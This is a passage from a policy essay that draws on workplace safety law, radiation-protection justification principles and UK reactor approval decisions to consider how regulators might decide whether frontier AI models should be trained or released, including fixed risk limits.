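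Some dangers may fall outside the duty because they come from other people's choices. In *Hampstead Heath Winter Swimming Club and Another v Corporation of London and Another*, decided in 2005, the owner of a London pond refused to let club members swim unsupervised because it feared liability if one of them came to harm. The High Court ruled that any risk would come from the swimmers' decision to swim, not from the owner's permission, and that letting them in would not count as conducting the owner's undertaking. A developer cannot convincingly make the same argument about criminals who misuse its model, because the swimmers were adults who knew the risks and accepted them, while the victims of an attack would not have chosen the risk. Supplying models is also plainly part of a developer's undertaking.

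### What Australian regulators tell companies

Australian guidance is more explicit about stopping. The country's model safety law defines "reasonably practicable" and lets a duty-holder consider cost only after assessing the risk and the ways to reduce it. Safe Work Australia's guidance on that definition, *The meaning of 'reasonably practicable'*, says it may be reasonable to require a duty-holder to eliminate a risk by "ceasing the relevant activity" if a significant risk of serious injury or illness remains after the duty-holder has considered every "affordable" control. A developer is in a similar position if it has run out of other safeguards and still thinks its AI model could help someone kill many people.

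Under a separate rule in the same guidance, a duty-holder "should not engage in the activity" if it cannot afford a control whose cost is not clearly out of proportion to the risk. ONRSR, the national rail safety regulator, repeats this rule for railways in *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), which adapts Safe Work Australia's text but leaves out the sentence about stopping an activity when a serious risk remains.

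The affordability rule could stop some developers even if safety law otherwise takes their activity as given. Suppose protecting a model's files from theft by a foreign government would cost £200 million, and this cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk. A developer with only £50 million could not keep the model with weaker protection. It would have to find the rest of the money or do without the model, while a richer company could go ahead. The regulator would only have to decide whether the company can protect the model properly, not whether the model is worth having. British law should lead to the same result, since HSE also disregards what a duty-holder can afford.

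Stopping an activity because the remaining risk is too serious goes further, since it applies even to companies that can pay for every required control. But both regulators quickly dismiss stopping in their worked examples. Safe Work Australia imagines a manufacturer whose workers could lose fingers or hands in a metal press. Stopping would remove the danger, but the guidance calls it "not a realistic alternative" because pressing metal is necessary to the manufacturing. ONRSR imagines a freight railway where a badly balanced load could derail a train and kill the crew. The company first considers stopping, but rejects it because moving freight is its "core business".

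Both companies could buy new equipment that removed much of the danger, which explains the outcome better than the fact that the activity was part of their core business. Giving up the business to remove the remaining danger would have been a vast sacrifice for a small gain in safety, so a proper weighing would probably have led to the same outcome. If being part of the core business were enough to let an activity continue, hardly any company would ever have to cease anything, and a frontier developer could always give that reason. A developer may have no equivalent equipment to buy, and Safe Work Australia's sentence about ceasing an activity is meant for that case.

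ONRSR does at least say that a rail operator must record its reasons for rejecting each control it considered, which would include stopping. It also says that the planned lifetime of an ageing asset may help determine whether operating it is still reasonably practicable. A company might therefore have to retire an old train while continuing to run its railway. Both documents are guidance, though, and the courts could disagree with them.

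### A task, a site or a line of business

An employer can stop work by suspending one task, closing a site, or giving up a whole line of business or never entering it. The broader the stoppage, the less support there is in the cases and guidance for saying that a duty to do what is reasonably practicable can require it.

Suspending a task is the easiest to justify. The owner of a dangerous machine may have to switch it off until it is repaired, and ONRSR mentions operational restrictions as a measure for companies awaiting a permanent fix. Howletts allows an exception when the dangerous task is the purpose of the work. Closing a site is a much larger sacrifice, but Latimer shows that the law does not rule it out if the danger is grave and the evidence supports it. The closure Mr Justice Pilcher had in mind was temporary, and the company would have kept its factory.

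None of these decisions required an employer to abandon a line of business on the ground that carrying it on was not reasonably practicable. Summers came closest to an outright ban, but it concerned one kind of machine and an absolute duty. HSE's treatment of nuclear power and the Australian worked examples both suggest that the choice of business is left to the employer. Safe Work Australia's sentence about ceasing an activity could be read more widely, but "activity" might mean anything from one operation on a press to everything the company does.

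Pausing a training run to repair a security flaw is much like suspending a task, because the developer resumes once the flaw is fixed. A duty to do what is reasonably practicable would cover such a pause without much argument.

Withholding one finished model is harder to classify. If the developer goes on selling its older models, it keeps its staff and most of its customers, so the decision looks more like closing part of a factory than leaving an industry. The reasoning in Latimer would allow a court to consider withholding the model, provided there was evidence about both the danger and the loss. The developer would cite Howletts and reply that releasing its most capable model is the work itself. That reply seems weaker than it was for the zoo, because a company can supply AI without supplying every model it has trained, whereas keepers cannot bond with tigers from outside the cage. The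 developer's argument would be stronger if it had only one model to sell.

If a model is the next in a series, deciding not to train it resembles cancelling a new workshop at an existing factory, and one can fairly call that a decision about how to run the business. If the company has never built a frontier model, refusing to begin is a decision not to enter the business. If an established developer decided never to train another frontier model, it would be ending a line of business, even if it survived on its older products. The view that the law takes the activity as given is strongest in these last two cases, because the choice is whether to have the undertaking at all rather than how to conduct it.

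The nuclear example depends on Parliament deciding whether nuclear power should be used, a question HSE leaves to it. No legislature has yet made a comparable decision about whether companies should build frontier models. Until one does, a safety law that takes the activity as given leaves that decision to the developers.

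## The case for a separate test, as in radiation protection

In radiation protection, the government or a regulator must agree that an activity should exist before a company can begin it. A similar law for AI would have a public body judge whether a frontier model is worth having.

### Three principles and their order

The scheme comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body founded in 1928 whose recommendations shape radiation law in many countries. The current version is *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, usually called Publication 103. Its first principle is justification, the test of whether an activity does more good than harm. The second, optimization, requires whoever runs a justified activity to keep the number of people exposed, their doses and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably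 achievable, given economic and social factors. The third, dose limitation, caps any one person's total exposure from regulated sources, whatever the benefits.

ICRP intends optimization only for situations that have already passed the justification test, and its dose limits cover exposures from practices that have passed it. A practice is a kind of activity that adds exposure, such as generating nuclear power. So a company can't defend a pointless practice by showing that the doses are tiny.

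The IAEA's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the idea into a formula. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with those used earlier, the net benefit of a practice is

N = G − (P + X + Y).

G is the gross benefit, P the cost of production without any protection, X the cost of protection and Y the money value of the harm that remains. A practice is justified only if N is positive. Once a practice passes this test, G and P are settled, and optimization in its simplest form means choosing the protection that minimizes X + Y.

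Suppose a practice has a gross benefit of £100 million and costs £60 million to run. Without protection it would do £50 million of harm, so N is −£10 million and the practice fails. Shielding that costs £10 million would cut the harm to £15 million, which raises N to £15 million. Doubling the shielding would cut the harm only to £12 million, so the extra £10 million isn't worth spending.

The example also shows that the order of justification and optimization is less strict than it looks, because the practice is justified only if one assumes some shielding. The IAEA's *Justification and optimization* accepts that justification depends partly on how much protection is possible. *Fit for purpose*, a review of German contributions to ICRP's next recommendations, notes that any estimate of dose at the first stage probably assumes some optimization. In practice, then, a regulator judges a proposal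 with a rough plan for protection, and the operator works out the details later.

### From "positive net benefit" to "more good than harm"

*Principle of Justification*, by Nobuhiko Ban, traces the principle to ICRP's Publication 1, which set no firm test. It said that nobody could yet strike a proper balance between the risks and benefits of radiation, and it left the final decision to each country, insofar as one country's operations did not affect others. That condition would matter for frontier models, since a model released in one country can do harm in another.

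Publication 26, in 1977, turned the idea into a rule that nobody should adopt a practice unless introducing it produces "a positive net benefit". A separate sentence required the drawbacks of countermeasures, such as action after an accident, to be weighed against the exposure they would prevent. Publication 60, in 1990, required a practice to benefit the exposed individuals or society enough to offset the radiation detriment, meaning the harm to health.

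Publication 103 brought practices and countermeasures under a single principle, that any decision altering people's exposure "should do more good than harm". A decision to reduce exposure therefore has to meet this test too. Ban's example is Fukushima, where protective measures kept doses low but the health of elderly people deteriorated after the evacuation. By the same logic, a regulator that ordered a developer to withdraw a widely used AI model would have to justify the order, just as the developer would have to justify the release.

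ICRP's test requires only that the net benefit be positive. It leaves out the search for the best alternative, which ICRP calls "a task beyond the responsibility of radiological protection authorities". A frontier model could pass such a test even if an older and safer model would do nearly as much good.

In European law, Article 5 of the 2013 Euratom directive requires member states to base their rules on all three principles. Governments must take decisions to introduce a practice "with the intent to ensure" that the benefit to individuals or society outweighs the health detriment. This test is narrower than ICRP's, which also counts other risks and costs. The reference to intent suggests that a decision does not become unlawful just because the benefits turn out smaller than expected.

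### Why ICRP keeps the questions apart

The two questions need different evidence. A government deciding whether a country should have nuclear power has to consider electricity prices, other energy sources and waste disposal, and radiation may be a small part of the decision. An engineer deciding how thick a shielding wall should be mainly needs to know what the wall costs and how much it would reduce the dose. This is why ICRP says that justification goes far beyond radiological protection.

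Different people are also responsible for justification and optimization. Under international safety standards led by the IAEA, the government or regulator is responsible for authorizing only justified practices. Governments also set the rules for optimization, but licensed companies must carry it out. Justification comes before a practice begins, whereas a plant's operators have to reconsider their protection for as long as the plant runs.

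The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), a federation of professional societies, defends this separation in its guiding principles on "reasonableness". IRPA worried that optimization had drifted towards pushing doses as low as possible. It tells people doing optimization to note that justification has already taken place and "not re-open that fundamental question". If they could reopen it, they could always reduce the dose further by abandoning the activity.

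If forgoing a model counts as an ordinary safeguard, the oddest result is that ALARP could forbid a model with a large net benefit. The same separation would prevent this, because a high disproportion factor would apply only to the choice of safeguards.

But a large D could still undo the first decision by forcing the developer to offer an approved model to only 1% of its intended users. This problem hardly arises in radiation protection, because ICRP describes optimization as maximizing the margin of benefit over harm, which in effect sets D at 1. A country that put a justification test before British-style ALARP would need something like IRPA's instruction, so that a developer would not have to restrict a model so much that it lost the benefits that justified it.

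A separate test also would not solve the problem of infinite severity that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises, because no finite benefit could outweigh an infinite harm.

### What dose limits add

Justification compares total benefits with total harms, so a practice can pass even if it does great harm to a few people. Suppose a practice brings £100 million of benefits after other costs but kills 20 of its 50 workers. At £2 million per death, the harm comes to £40 million, so the practice passes. Optimization would not save the workers either if further protection cost more than it was worth.

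Dose limits rule this out. A common limit is 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 millisievert a year for the public. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for its effect on the body. At a rough added cancer risk of 5% per sievert, those doses carry risks of about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000. ICRP also recommends constraints on the dose a person may receive from any one source, to keep optimization from producing very unequal results. Patients are exempt from dose limits because treating a tumour may require a large dose and the patient gets the benefit.

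*Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* links dose limits to whether a risk is tolerable and optimization to whether reducing it further is reasonable. This resembles HSE's triangle, but the radiation scheme adds an explicit decision on whether the benefits justify taking the risk at all.

### How well justification works in practice

Critics can point to an IAEA article which concedes that regulators may sometimes have skipped the first step, authorizing practices without questioning whether the benefit to society outweighed the harm. *Fit for purpose* says one can take for granted that using radiation in medicine does more good than harm overall. That assumption is reasonable for medicine as a whole but is little evidence that a particular scan is justified. In the talk *Why we need to reinforce and actualize the principle of justification*,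 the paediatric radiologist Sergio Salerno suggests that perhaps a third of what radiologists do is excessive or unneeded.

Since 1996, ICRP has applied justification in medicine at three levels. The first concerns the use of radiation in medicine generally, the second a particular procedure for a particular purpose, and the third that procedure for an individual patient. Assuming justification at the first level then does less damage, provided doctors take the other two seriously.

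Justification also gets less guidance. Most ICRP publications focus on optimization, according to Salerno. This is partly because optimization is more technical and operators face it every day, whereas ICRP regards much of justification as outside its expertise. The IAEA has published a guide to the procedure for justifying practices, but a government that follows it must still decide how many cancers a given benefit is worth.

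Another complaint is that governments seldom revisit their decisions. In *Application of the principle of Justification*, Andy Mayall (2023) lists difficulties that include important knowledge emerging after a decision and practices that were already established when the principle was extended to them. He also asks how to treat nuclear projects whose planners left waste as an afterthought. The principle allows for review, since ICRP defines justification as covering the benefits of "introducing or continuing" an activity. Britain's regulations also provide for a review of existing practices when new information appears about their efficacy or consequences. But a government might not use that power, especially once an industry has grown up around the practice.

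### What Task Group 124 has reported

ICRP set up Task Group 124, chaired by Ban, in 2022 to work out what "more good than harm" means in society today and on what basis to judge it. The group's web page, *Task Group 124*, lists open questions that include how to compare economic benefits with harm to health, how to balance individual rights against the common good, and who is responsible for the final decision. These questions remain open 45 years after Publication 26, which suggests that the test is very hard to apply.

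Salerno's talk outlines the group's planned report. The group intends to emphasize that society is the ultimate judge of justification, that decisions always involve uncertainty, and that justification overlaps with optimization. It also wants the rigour of the process to match the size of the risk and the complexity of the issue. The outline includes reviewing past decisions and the distribution of benefits and harms.

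Two disputes that Salerno lists bear directly on AI. One is whether justification should extend to alternative methods, contrary to the narrow test in Publication 103. The other concerns potential exposure, which may never happen, such as exposure from an accidental release of radiation. Publication 60 suggested including the probability of the event in the calculation of harm, but the group asks whether it is practical to treat potential and actual exposures alike. Most of the catastrophic harm people fear from frontier models is potential in this sense, so AI regulators would be relying on the less settled part of the theory.

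After a committee meeting in October 2025, ICRP (2025) reported that the group was exploring whether to extend something like medicine's three tiers to other uses of radiation. The group was also trying to describe more clearly how to assess justification and optimization, in words and in numbers. It plans a public consultation on its draft report, but in September 2026 its web page listed no progress after 2023.

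### The same structure for frontier models

Applied to frontier models, the three principles might look like this.

| Principle | Question for a frontier model | Who answers it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Would the model do more good than harm with its planned safeguards in place? | Government or regulator, before training or release |
| Optimization | Has the developer taken every reasonably practicable safeguard? | Developer, under supervision, for as long as anyone uses the model |
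| Dose limitation | Does anyone face too high a risk from all frontier models together? | Government sets the cap and the regulator enforces it |

The cap would protect people such as residents of a country with weak hospitals, who might face much more danger from an engineered epidemic than the model's typical user does.

A government would also have to decide what counts as the practice. If it is "building frontier models", one favourable decision could cover every later model, however capable. Treating each model as a separate practice would require the regulator to repeat the full assessment at every release. Medicine's tiers suggest a compromise, with a general decision on frontier models, a second on each model that is much more capable than the last, and a third on particular users or uses. A large jump in capability would then count as new information that reopens an earlier approval.

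The analogy is weakest where radiation protection depends on the sievert. Experts can convert different kinds of radiation striking different organs into this one unit and add up what a person receives from several sources. They can also measure a worker's exposure long before anyone falls ill. AI risk has no such unit, so nobody can add how much a model helps hackers to how much it helps someone make a pathogen and compare the sum with an annual limit. The estimated chance of death could be used instead, but it is very uncertain for frontier models.

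The lack of a unit like radiation dose is a bigger problem for the cap than for the justification test. Even in radiation protection, a government has to weigh cancers against electricity or scientific knowledge, and measuring the dose doesn't settle how to compare them. A separate problem is that it may not be possible to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model well enough.

### Proposals from writers on AI

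Many writers on AI want a regulator to approve models in advance, but usually on the basis of risk alone. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would make developers show that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might eventually approve frontier training runs beforehand, and says that a run should not go ahead unless they are assured that the risks are low enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval partly because developers know much more about their models than anyone else does. Like justification in radiation protection, approval under these proposals comes before the activity, but the first two could allow a useless model with little risk and block an immensely valuable one with slightly more.

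*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar emphasis among researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons on domestic AI safety. They are interested in risk thresholds, accident liability and incident reporting systems.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to justification. It argues that the benefits of open frontier models, which anyone can download, currently seem to outweigh the risks they add. It treats this judgement as partly technical and partly political, and makes it one of the tasks of a governance regime. In ICRP's terms, the regime would be justifying a practice.

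Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) separate the questions in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, but they don't propose a test of net benefit. Their method requires decision-makers to explain why they framed a decision as they did, separately from arguing that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about whether anyone should build superintelligent AI. A developer following the method would find it harder to plan how to release a model safely without first explaining why it was right to plan for release.

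William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, makes the most explicit proposal. His *Principles for the AGI Race* says that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The case for net benefit should examine benefits as rigorously as risks, and independent people should review it. Saunders would prefer a safety case showing that the risk is acceptably low regardless of the system's benefits, but he doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to produce one. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides would not be enough and that ten times might be, because the estimates could be badly wrong.

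A tenfold margin would restore the strict result that a separate test was meant to avoid. A model whose benefits were 7.5 times its expected harm would fail, as it would under ALARP with D at 10. One reader of *Principles for the AGI Race* objected that such a margin would probably cripple many responsible developers, though it might still be good policy. Another preferred to ask how many people without a conflict of interest had examined the decision and whether they agreed.

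Saunders then withdrew the tenfold margin for risks to human survival and suggested requiring something like a 95% chance that the decision is net-positive, allowing for bias. Under that wording, a model with a 1 in 500 chance of killing a million people could pass even if its benefits were trivial, because it has a 99.8% chance of avoiding the disaster. The rule works better if it requires 95% confidence that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, because expected harm reflects the number of deaths as well as their probability.

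## How governments have judged reactors and radioactive products

In Britain, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004) forbid anyone from starting a new "class or type of practice" that exposes people to radiation until the government has found the practice to be justified. Anyone who ignores an enforcement notice can go to prison for up to two years.

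### From application to decision

Anyone may apply for a decision. For reactors, the applicant has been the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body. A company that wants to make or import a new kind of radioactive consumer product must apply before it begins. The Secretary of State, a UK cabinet minister, decides applications for nuclear power and can demand more information or hold a public inquiry. The minister must consult the nuclear safety regulator, the public health agency, HSE and several other bodies. A decision in favour of a new reactor takes effect through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve.

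Since 2018 the person deciding whether a practice is justified must be "functionally separate" from anyone who promotes or uses it. Earlier decisions show why this separation matters. In 2010 the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) was responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and judging whether new reactors were justified. It explained its approval of the EPR, a large Franco-German reactor, in a decision document with the same title as the Regulations, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2010). The document listed justification itself among the "facilitative actions" by which the government was helping companies to invest in nuclear power. The environment ministry took over these decisions in 2020.

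The Regulations, like the Euratom directive, weigh benefits only against harm to health, but ministers judging reactors have also considered waste, environmental damage and the economic cost of an accident. They have weighed these against low-carbon electricity, secure energy supplies and jobs. DECC did not compare nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, or one reactor design with another, and it left questions about particular sites to later stages. It also held that it did not have to consider harm abroad, though it looked at uranium mining because members of the public had raised it. A similar test for AI could approve a model used mostly in Britain even if most of the people it harmed were abroad.

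A practice is new if nobody lawfully carried out a practice of the same class in the UK before 6 February 2018 and no minister has approved it since. Older practices may continue even if they have never passed the test. A similar rule for AI would exempt every kind of model already on sale when the law took effect.

In Britain, anyone may ask for a review of an existing practice if there is important new evidence, including evidence about other technologies with the same objective. A better alternative can therefore reopen a decision, even though ICRP's test doesn't include a search for the best one. By analogy, a safer AI model that did the same job could be grounds for reconsidering a dangerous one. The minister must consider a review but need not carry one out. If a review finds against the practice, the minister sets a date by which everyone must stop it.

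### The reactor decisions

In 2008 the Nuclear Industry Association applied for approval of four reactor designs. In October 2010 DECC approved two of them, the EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000, an American design. DECC approved the UK ABWR, a boiling-water reactor by Hitachi-GE, in a 2014 decision document, and regulations put that decision into effect in 2015.

The latest approval is for the Rolls-Royce SMR, a small modular reactor that the company intends to build largely from factory-made parts. The environment secretary announced the approval in March 2026 (Kraev, *UK Government Grants Nuclear Justification For Rolls-Royce SMR Design*, 2026). The UK government's decision document, also titled after the Regulations, gives the reasons. The regulations to put the approval into effect went before Parliament on 3 June, and Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the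 RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records a Lords committee debate on 7 July.

The table sets out what applicants and ministers put on each side. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv).

| Design | Applied | Main benefits claimed | Harm estimated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | June 2008 | Shared an application with the EPR that made most of its case for new reactors in general | Same legal dose limits as the EPR | Approved October 2010 |
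| EPR | June 2008 | 1,600–1,660 MW per reactor; a new fleet would save 1.7 billion tonnes of CO2 over 60 years compared with gas | Public: at most 0.3 mSv a year from a new source. Workers: legal limit of 20 mSv a year | Approved October 2010 |
| UK ABWR | December 2013 | 1,350 MW per reactor; a new fleet would save 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 over 60 years compared with Britain's non-nuclear mix | Same limits as the EPR | Approved December 2014 |
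| Rolls-Royce SMR | July 2024 | 470 MW per reactor; up to 3,000 jobs on site at the peak of construction | Public: below 0.3 mSv a year. Workers: 10 mSv a year on average, as an upper bound | Approved March 2026 |
| LFR-AS-200 | April 2024 | 200 MW per reactor of steady, flexible, low-carbon power | Applicant argues that the benefits far outweigh any risks | Apparently undecided |

The last design is a lead-cooled reactor from the company newcleo. The Nuclear Industry Association's *newcleo's Lead Fast Reactor first new design to be submitted for consideration* emphasizes its passive safety systems, which work without pumps or operators. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported in June 2025 that the government had cleared the way for regulators to begin a detailed review. Newcleo plans to fuel the reactor with mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. DECC expressly excluded such fuel from its EPR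 and ABWR decisions, so ministers could not simply reuse their earlier reasoning.

No minister has refused to justify a reactor design under the Regulations, but ministers never decided on two of the four designs in the 2008 application. One developer withdrew from regulators' parallel safety assessment, and the other suspended its involvement. Some weak proposals may therefore be dropped before a minister has to reject them.

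### What the harm figures leave out

Most of the harm figures in the table are legal limits, and the ministers reasoned that the law would keep doses below them. DECC put the risk of fatal cancer at 1 in 20,000 per mSv, so the limit of 0.3 mSv implies a risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year for the most exposed neighbours. The government accepted that nobody could confirm workers' doses for the Rolls-Royce design until the company finished it.

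These ceilings apply to normal operation. The dose limits do not cover accidents, according to *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, the UK government's guidance for businesses that handle radioactive substances. The government said that the health effects of an accident at a Rolls-Royce SMR involved too many variables to quantify fully. It cited a 2017 study that found a large nuclear accident in Britain could cost tens of billions of pounds, and it relied on the reactor's safety features and on regulators to keep the risk low.

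DECC admitted that it was weighing things "not obviously comparable in their substance and effect" but did not see this as an obstacle. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose 1,000 people near an EPR each received the full 0.3 mSv every year for 60 years. At DECC's figure for cancer risk, that would cause 0.9 deaths, a harm of £1.8 million at £2 million per death. If the reactor ran 90% of the time and sold power at £50 per megawatt-hour, it would earn about £630 million in one year. Even if only a tenth of that were net benefit, it would far exceed the harm from routine exposure.

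Accidents matter more, but the benefit still exceeds their expected cost by a wide margin. If an accident would cost £50 billion, its chance would have to reach about 1 in 800 a year before the expected cost equalled a net benefit of £63 million. British regulators would not license a reactor anywhere near that dangerous, so a minister can approve one without precise estimates. Approving a frontier model without them would be much harder, because the chance of catastrophe is so uncertain.

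Some members of the public told DECC to wait until it knew more about the EPR. DECC replied that it could make informed assumptions from similar reactors, and that later stages of regulation would provide further safeguards. A minister judging an AI model could give the same reply only if the country also had regulators able to inspect models, restrict their use and withdraw them.

Justification may soon matter less even for reactors. Burges Salmon's *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* describes a proposal by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to treat a reactor as justified once it has planning permission, a site licence or has passed the second stage of the regulators' design assessment. Planning authorities weigh a project's benefits against its harms, but the design assessment covers safety, security and the environment, so a reactor could count as justified merely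 because its design passed a technical review. The equivalent for AI would be to presume that any model safe enough to release does more good than harm.

### Toys, smoke detectors and lightning conductors

British law bans some radioactive products outright, so an applicant cannot win approval for them by showing that the dose is tiny. The 2004 Regulations ban companies from knowingly or recklessly adding radioactive substances to toys or personal ornaments. They also ban the import and export of such goods and of radioactive cosmetics.

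Ionization smoke detectors have fared better, and both Britain and the United States allow them. Each contains a speck of americium-241, whose radiation lets a small current flow through the air inside. Smoke interrupts the current and sets off the alarm. A detector gives the people who live with it far less than a thousandth of the public dose limit, and may save their lives. Optical detectors can do much of the same job without radioactive material, and evidence of this kind could prompt Britain to review ionization detectors.

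From the 1980s onwards, France, Spain and many other countries stopped the installation of radioactive lightning conductors because they did not work as advertised. Several have since removed old ones. Manufacturers had fixed radium or americium to the rods and claimed that the radiation would draw lightning from further away, but tests did not show that these rods protected buildings better than ordinary ones. The dose to people on the ground was small, but there was no extra benefit to justify it.

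The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose policy on radioactive consumer products goes back to 1965, considers both how much exposure a product causes and how useful it appears to be. The Commission generally accepts the risk if exposures are a very small fraction of the limits, and weighs the benefits more carefully if they are higher. It treats toys, novelties and jewellery as having marginal benefit, and is stricter with ordinary shop goods that children might mishandle. A regulator could treat AI models similarly, briefly reviewing those that add little risk and fully assessing the benefits of dangerous ones.

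Airport body scanners show how the availability of an alternative can determine whether a product is allowed. Backscatter X-ray scanners give roughly 0.0001 mSv per scan, so a traveller would need about 10,000 scans to reach the annual public limit. In 2011 the European Union nevertheless left them off its list of permitted airport scanners, citing health, and allowed scanners that use radio waves instead. American airports removed their X-ray body scanners in 2013, mainly because the manufacturer could not supply privacy software in time.

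British law now has special rules for scanning people with X-rays for non-medical purposes. The general class of scanning must be justified, and each operator also needs its own approval for the particular use. The operator must either justify every exposure or review the practice regularly and report the results. Doses must stay well below the ordinary limits, and people must give informed consent unless a law enforcement authority is scanning them. If an operator breaks the terms of its approval and ignores a warning, the government can withdraw the approval.

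### Do large projects get an easier test?

Governments have refused products with small benefits more readily than large strategic projects. A net-benefit test should produce this pattern to some extent, because a reactor can supply a city with electricity, while a glowing toy offers a child little more than an ordinary toy does. A small product can still pass if it does something valuable, as the smoke detector did, but the radioactive lightning conductor failed because it had no added benefit. The two records are also not strictly comparable, since ministers examined the reactors one by one but banned radioactive toys as a category.

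The government's interests also seem to favour large projects. Well before the Rolls-Royce decision, the state had awarded the project a grant of up to £210 million, and Great British Energy - Nuclear, a public body, had chosen Rolls-Royce SMR as its preferred bidder. The body later signed a contract for three reactors, and it says a state investment fund is also committing up to £599 million. The environment secretary was formally separate from the ministry promoting nuclear power but belonged to the same government, and a refusal would have wrecked one of that government's main energy policies.

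The government also dropped a planned second consultation, on the proposed decision, because it considered the evidence strong enough already. The law did not require this consultation, though DECC had held one for each of its earlier approvals. The UK minister's decision covers Scotland, although the Scottish Government opposes new nuclear plants that use current technology. Scotland keeps its own planning powers, so the decision does not oblige it to accept a reactor.

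The approvals may still have been right, since reactors would probably pass even a strict test. But four approvals of projects with large margins of benefit over harm are weak evidence of whether ministers would stop a harmful project that they badly wanted. Frontier models are more like reactors than toys here, because governments may see them as a source of economic growth or military strength. A justification test for AI would probably be a formality unless it could bind a government that had already invested in the models.

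### What a single decision covers

The outcome can also depend on what the minister treats as one practice. DECC noted in its ABWR decision that neither the Regulations nor the European directive behind them defines a "class or type of practice". In 2008 the Nuclear Industry Association applied for a single decision on "light water cooled, water moderated thermal reactors using evolutionary designs". DECC split the application into four, one for each design. If it had accepted the broad version, one approval would have covered designs whose developers later dropped out of the safety assessment. The Rolls-Royce SMR, another water-cooled reactor, might then not have needed its own decision.

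About a fifth of respondents to the consultation on the Rolls-Royce design thought it belonged to an existing class. The government disagreed because Britain had no small modular reactors in operation and the design differed from the large ones already approved. Yet it cited thousands of reactor-years of experience with similar large reactors as evidence that this one would be reliable. Both positions are defensible, since a design may be new in some ways and familiar in others. Relying on past experience is riskier with AI, because the danger of a new frontier model may come from the very abilities its predecessors lacked.

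Each approval covers a design but does not limit how many reactors companies may build. Mayall says the principle is difficult to apply partly because it can be applied at different scales, from national programmes down to specific technologies. For AI, the practice could be frontier models in general, a class of models with similar capabilities, or a single model.

Some invented figures show how much the choice matters:

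| Model | Benefits | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £40 billion | £1 billion | £39 billion |
| B | £50 billion | £2 billion | £48 billion |
| C | £10 billion | £15 billion | −£5 billion |
| All three | £100 billion | £18 billion | £82 billion |

If the practice being judged is "frontier models", all three models pass together, although society would be £5 billion better off without model C. Model C would fail if it were judged on its own.

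The reactor precedents support judging each model separately, but the procedure is slow. DECC took 28 months from application to decision on the EPR and 12 on the ABWR, and the government took 20 on the Rolls-Royce SMR. AI companies often replace their best models faster than this. They also keep changing models after release, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, so a regulator would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. DECC faced a mild version of this problem when it asked the public how to handle later changes to the named reactors.

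A capability class looks like the better compromise. The government might define one as general-purpose models that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The first model with that capability would need a full justification decision. For later models in the class, each developer would need a shorter approval, as each operator of X-ray scanning does. That approval would carry conditions and could be withdrawn.

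The class would have to account for benefits as well as dangers. Two models might help an attacker equally, but one might also speed up vaccine research while the other mostly wrote advertisements. Classifying a model before training would also be difficult. A reactor's designers can specify its fuel, coolant and power before construction, but an AI developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training. A regulator that required a decision before training would have to classify the model based on a forecast, then check the forecast before release.

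## The case for a fixed limit on risk

A minister who justifies a reactor has to conclude that its benefits outweigh its harm. A fixed limit on risk makes that judgement unnecessary in each new case. Someone decides in advance how much risk is too much, and a developer may not build or release a model whose risk exceeds the limit, however much good it might do. It then doesn't matter whether forgoing a model counts as a safeguard, because the developer must withhold the model anyway if no safeguard brings the risk within the limit.

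Sixteen AI companies accepted this idea around the time of a 2024 summit in South Korea. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also committed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep the risks below those thresholds.

### HSE's numbers

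HSE says limits of this kind are based on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so it could allow a sufficiently valuable activity to expose people nearby to almost any danger. The top line of the tolerability triangle sets such a limit.

HSE sets that limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who must bear a risk for the sake of society as a whole. Under a separate limit for disasters, a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 per year that a single event will kill 50 or more people is intolerable. That figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit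 even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

These limits leave room for judgment. HSE calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and it does not list the "exceptional reasons" that would let an activity above the line continue. It also says that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war, which a government in an AI race could cite to justify accepting more risk. The limits also "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in farming, forestry and related work was about 1 in 13,000, far below the limit for workers.

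Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people in a country of 70 million. The average resident's added risk of death is 1 in 700,000 a year. That is well within the limit for the public and close to the 1 in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable, although the model would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. The model would exceed the disaster limit, however, because 1 in 1,000 is five times the permitted frequency.

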